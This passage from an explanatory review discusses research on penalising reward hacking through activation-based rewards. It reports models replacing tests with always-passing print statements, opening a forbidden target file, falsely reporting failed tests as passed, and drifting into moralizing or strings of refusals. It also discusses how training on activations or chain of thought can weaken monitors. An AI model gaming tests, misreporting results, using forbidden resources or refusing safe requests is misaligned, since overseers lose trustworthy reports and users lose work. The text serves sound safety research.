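At first the models rewrote the tests badly, adding checks that their own programs failed. After about 10 training steps they mostly went back to attempting the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to cheating sooner, which suggests that they cheated because they earned too little reward from correct solutions.

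The remedy changes the reward before the training algorithm, GRPO, compares solutions to the same problem. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a solution's shortcut score exceeds the average for that problem. If z is above zero, the reward is multiplied by

1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Other solutions keep their full reward.

Wu and Tang call this a discount, but with their main setting, α = 2, it turns a positive reward negative. Suppose a program that cheats successfully has z = 1. With α = 1, its reward falls from 3.5 to about 0.94, still more than the 0.5 that an honest program gets if it compiles but fails. With α = 2, it falls to about −1.62. This could explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%.

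The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model cheated when it could rewrite the tests, and the percentage it solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini cheats | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama cheats | Llama solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Direction removed while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language model that judges the text | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
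| Penalty from activations | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No penalty, and no access to the tests in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

With α = 2, an honest solution also loses its reward if its shortcut score is above average. Even so, models trained without access to the tests learned to solve about as many problems with the penalty as without it.

The judge in the third row was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which assessed whether a solution seemed to exploit the tests. Its penalty is behaviorist, so comparing it with the activation-based penalty is a rough test of Byrnes's argument. The activation-based penalty did better by about 7 percentage points on one model and 8.5 on the other. But the judge's prompt was deliberately general, and a simple program could have checked whether the tests had changed. Wu and Tang accept that preventing the model from editing the tests would normally be easier.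 Their result matters more as evidence that a direction found in ordinary sentences can be used to detect and discourage cheating in code.

### A forbidden file

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty learned on one task would also reduce cheating on another. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3 and 7 can make 23 with 3 × 7 + 2. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. The target itself was in a file named target.txt, which the model was instructed not to open.

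A model that succeeded on attempt n earned

0.8 + 0.2/n

which is 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth. Failure earned 0. The model could therefore gain by learning the exact target immediately. It could open the file, or it could discover that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Fel and colleagues counted the second method as honest, because it didn't use the forbidden file.

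They found directions in two ways. One was a probe trained on the model's activations as it began permitted and forbidden actions. The other was the difference between average activations for honest and cheating solutions to general software problems. The score for a response was the highest score of any token in it. If s is the number of standard deviations by which this exceeds the average of 32 responses to the same problem, then

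new reward = reward − λs

where λ is at most 0.4. Suppose one response opens the file, succeeds immediately and has s = 2. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.2. An honest response that succeeds on the second attempt with s = −0.5 rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

The value of λ shrinks as the 32 rewards become more similar, and it is zero when they are equal. If all 32 responses opened the file and succeeded on the first attempt, none would lose any reward. The penalty therefore has to take effect before cheating becomes universal.

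Before training, the model opened the file in about 15% of responses. Without a penalty, this rose to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With penalties based on the real directions, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

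As a comparison, the researchers discarded every response that opened the file, which worked in only one of three runs. But discarding a response only prevents it from being rewarded, while the penalty can push its reward below that of other responses. A better comparison would have subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever a record of the model's actions showed that it had opened the file. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty had to come from activations.

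Fel and colleagues then gave the models 512 fairly easy chess puzzles, along with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess in this experiment.

| Model | Share of puzzles on which it opened the file | Share solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Trained on Countdown without a penalty | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Penalty read from its own activations | At most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
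| Penalty read from a frozen model | At most 0.004 | 0.71 |

A rate of 0.004 is about two puzzles in 512. The penalized models had learned something broader than to avoid target.txt. But the two tasks are very similar, and a habit of leaving forbidden files alone would be enough to prevent cheating on both. The unpenalized model's cheating also transferred to chess, so transfer doesn't require a reward based on activations. A direct penalty for opening the file might have transferred just as well.

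### Reading a frozen model

In the last row of the table, the penalty came from the activations of a separate model that read each response and was never changed by training. The difference in honest solving, 0.71 against 0.48 to 0.60, has several possible explanations. A frozen model always gives the same text the same score, while a reading from the model in training can change with every update. The frozen model may also have been better at recognizing cheating. Fel and colleagues identify it as Qwen3.6-35B, which is about four times the size of the model they trained, although they later call it a "frozen-base" model. Chance could also have contributed, because each result averages only three training runs and the two methods did equally well on Countdown.

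A second experiment gives some evidence about freezing alone, because its reader was a frozen copy of the model from before training. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been altered to stop it refusing requests. The reward came entirely from an activation direction that separated harmful answers from safe ones, apart from a limit on how far the models could move from their original behavior.

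The harmfulness of Mistral's answers to dangerous requests fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the reward was read from the model itself or from the frozen copy. Both versions answered 80% of a set of safe requests, down from 98%. Llama answered slightly more safe requests with the frozen copy, 86% against 80%. These figures each come from a single run, but they suggest that freezing the reader makes little difference by itself. This makes the size of the reader a more plausible explanation for the gap in chess.

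Freezing the reader doesn't prevent reward hacking. Mistral and Llama were rewarded only for harmlessness, so useless answers could still earn a high reward. In longer runs, Mistral's answers to dangerous requests grew into moralizing speeches and Llama's into strings of refusal phrases. Their harmfulness scores stayed at 0.01, but they answered only 40% and 58% of the safe requests, respectively.

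A frozen reader's activations depend only on the text it reads, so a reward based on them is external and, in Byrnes's terms, behaviorist, much like the reward from a reward model. If the reader is a copy of the model being trained, the two models' activations match at the start but diverge as training continues. The best chess result used a frozen reader, so its reward depended on what the trained model wrote rather than on that model's own activations. This result is therefore weaker evidence for Byrnes's proposal than the results from the other penalized models.

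### Rewards without an answer key

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, has also used probes to reward models on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies this to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. If a model invents a birthplace while writing a biography, its activations may show that it has little basis for the claim. A probe can detect this and lower the reward without anyone looking up the birthplace.

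A confidence reward also needs no answer key, but it favors certainty of any kind, while a probe can target one property, such as whether a particular claim is well supported.

Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, with each intervention about 90 times cheaper than one that used a language model as a judge. Part of the reduction comes from running probes while the model answers questions, rather than from training. A probe of this kind also depends on what the model represents, so if the model has learned a false birthplace and represents it as a known fact, the probe is likely to score it as correct.

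### A state that makes cheating more likely

The shortcut direction represents something close to the cheating itself. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a state that comes before cheating. They had models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, that were going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and never stated outright how the task was going. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a "going badly" direction.

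One experiment tested what the direction measured by telling models that a program had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. The score rose with N, up to about ten failures, but not with M.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no program could pass without cheating. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, its score rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of its activations, while it barely changed in runs without cheating. However, most of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so cheating did not begin at a fixed level.

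A rising score could accompany cheating without causing it, so the researchers changed the activations directly. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced cheating from 97% to 39%. On another, adding the same amount raised it from 41% to 87%. Subtracting a random direction had no effect, and subtracting a direction for desperation reduced cheating only to 64%. After the moderate subtraction, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it submitted honest attempts for longer.

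This is good evidence of a causal effect in Qwen, although the changes were about ten times larger than the natural rise before cheating. The effect was less consistent in other models. In Gemma-4-31B, cheating could be both increased and decreased on one task but didn't change on another, where the instructions didn't make clear whether copying was allowed. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating.

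Less of the "going badly" state means less cheating, but penalizing the state in training would penalize honest failure more than cheating. After Qwen cheated, its score for the state fell to 0.8%, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs that kept failing honestly. A penalty of 0.1 for each percentage point would subtract 0.56 per turn from the reward in honest runs and only 0.08 in cheating ones. A reward for reducing the state, like the drive-reduction reward for hunger, would reinforce cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that even in ordinary training, if cheating both earns reward and ends the state, very hard tasks could strengthen the tendency to cheat when things go badly.

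When the researchers doubled the moderate subtraction, the model stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. A penalty on the state might likewise favor a model that doesn't register its own failures. This is a prediction, since nobody in the study trained a model with such a penalty, but it is a strong reason to avoid penalizing a state that also carries useful information.

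Penalizing a state that represents cheating seems safer than penalizing the model's awareness of failure, but a high score for that state doesn't always mean that the model is about to cheat. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, trained versions of a Qwen model on different proportions of reward-hacking examples and put them in a text game where they could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, so a penalty based on the score alone would have fallen hardest on it. But the version trained on an equal mix of reward-hacking and ordinary examples exploited the game far more often, in 45% of its actions. Wilhelm and Kao predicted bad actions more accurately when they also took into account the model's uncertainty and its situation.

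### The dispute over training on these readings

Like Byrnes, supporters of this kind of training start from the problem that two models can earn the same reward for different reasons. Fel and colleagues argue that developers can use activations to specify how a model should solve a task, as well as what result it should reach. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss how to shape what training favors instead of working against it. The strongest evidence for this kind of training is the transfer to chess, because developers can't anticipate every task on which a model might cheat.

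Critics want to keep activations as an independent check on whether training has worked. Training on a reading can make it less reliable, so a good score would be weaker evidence that the training worked. According to Fel and colleagues, both the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Baker and colleagues at OpenAI give this concern as a reason to avoid such training altogether.

The value of an untouched check depends on how well training on the reading works. Suppose that 10 of 100 models would secretly cheat and an untouched check catches 9 of them, so 1 escapes. If the training reduces the number of cheating models to 2 but the check then catches only half of them, 1 still escapes. If the training weakens the check just as much but doesn't reduce the number of cheating models, 5 escape. The developer can't easily tell these two cases apart, because the training has weakened the check that would have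 distinguished them.

Fel and colleagues reply that new probes, fitted after training, could still detect the unwanted behavior in most of their experiments. This is encouraging, but fitting a new probe requires known examples, and a developer may not have any if the model cheats in a way nobody has noticed. They also leave open whether their results would hold for the largest models. One compromise is to train on some readings and reserve others for checking, though this helps only if the reserved readings stay reliable.

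OpenAI is cautious about training on a related signal, a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, but researchers worry that changes in training could undermine this monitoring. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which means hiding it from the language models that score responses.

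OpenAI's policy is to keep the chain of thought from graders during training, but automated graders accidentally saw it in the training of some recent models. OpenAI's investigation left it less concerned about these incidents, but it kept the policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Even if a developer hid a model's reasoning from graders, penalizing activations across the whole response would still train the model on its reasoning, because the penalty would cover activations produced during that reasoning. To avoid this, the developer would have to read activations only while the model acts or writes its answer, and would then miss any sign of cheating that appeared only in the reasoning.
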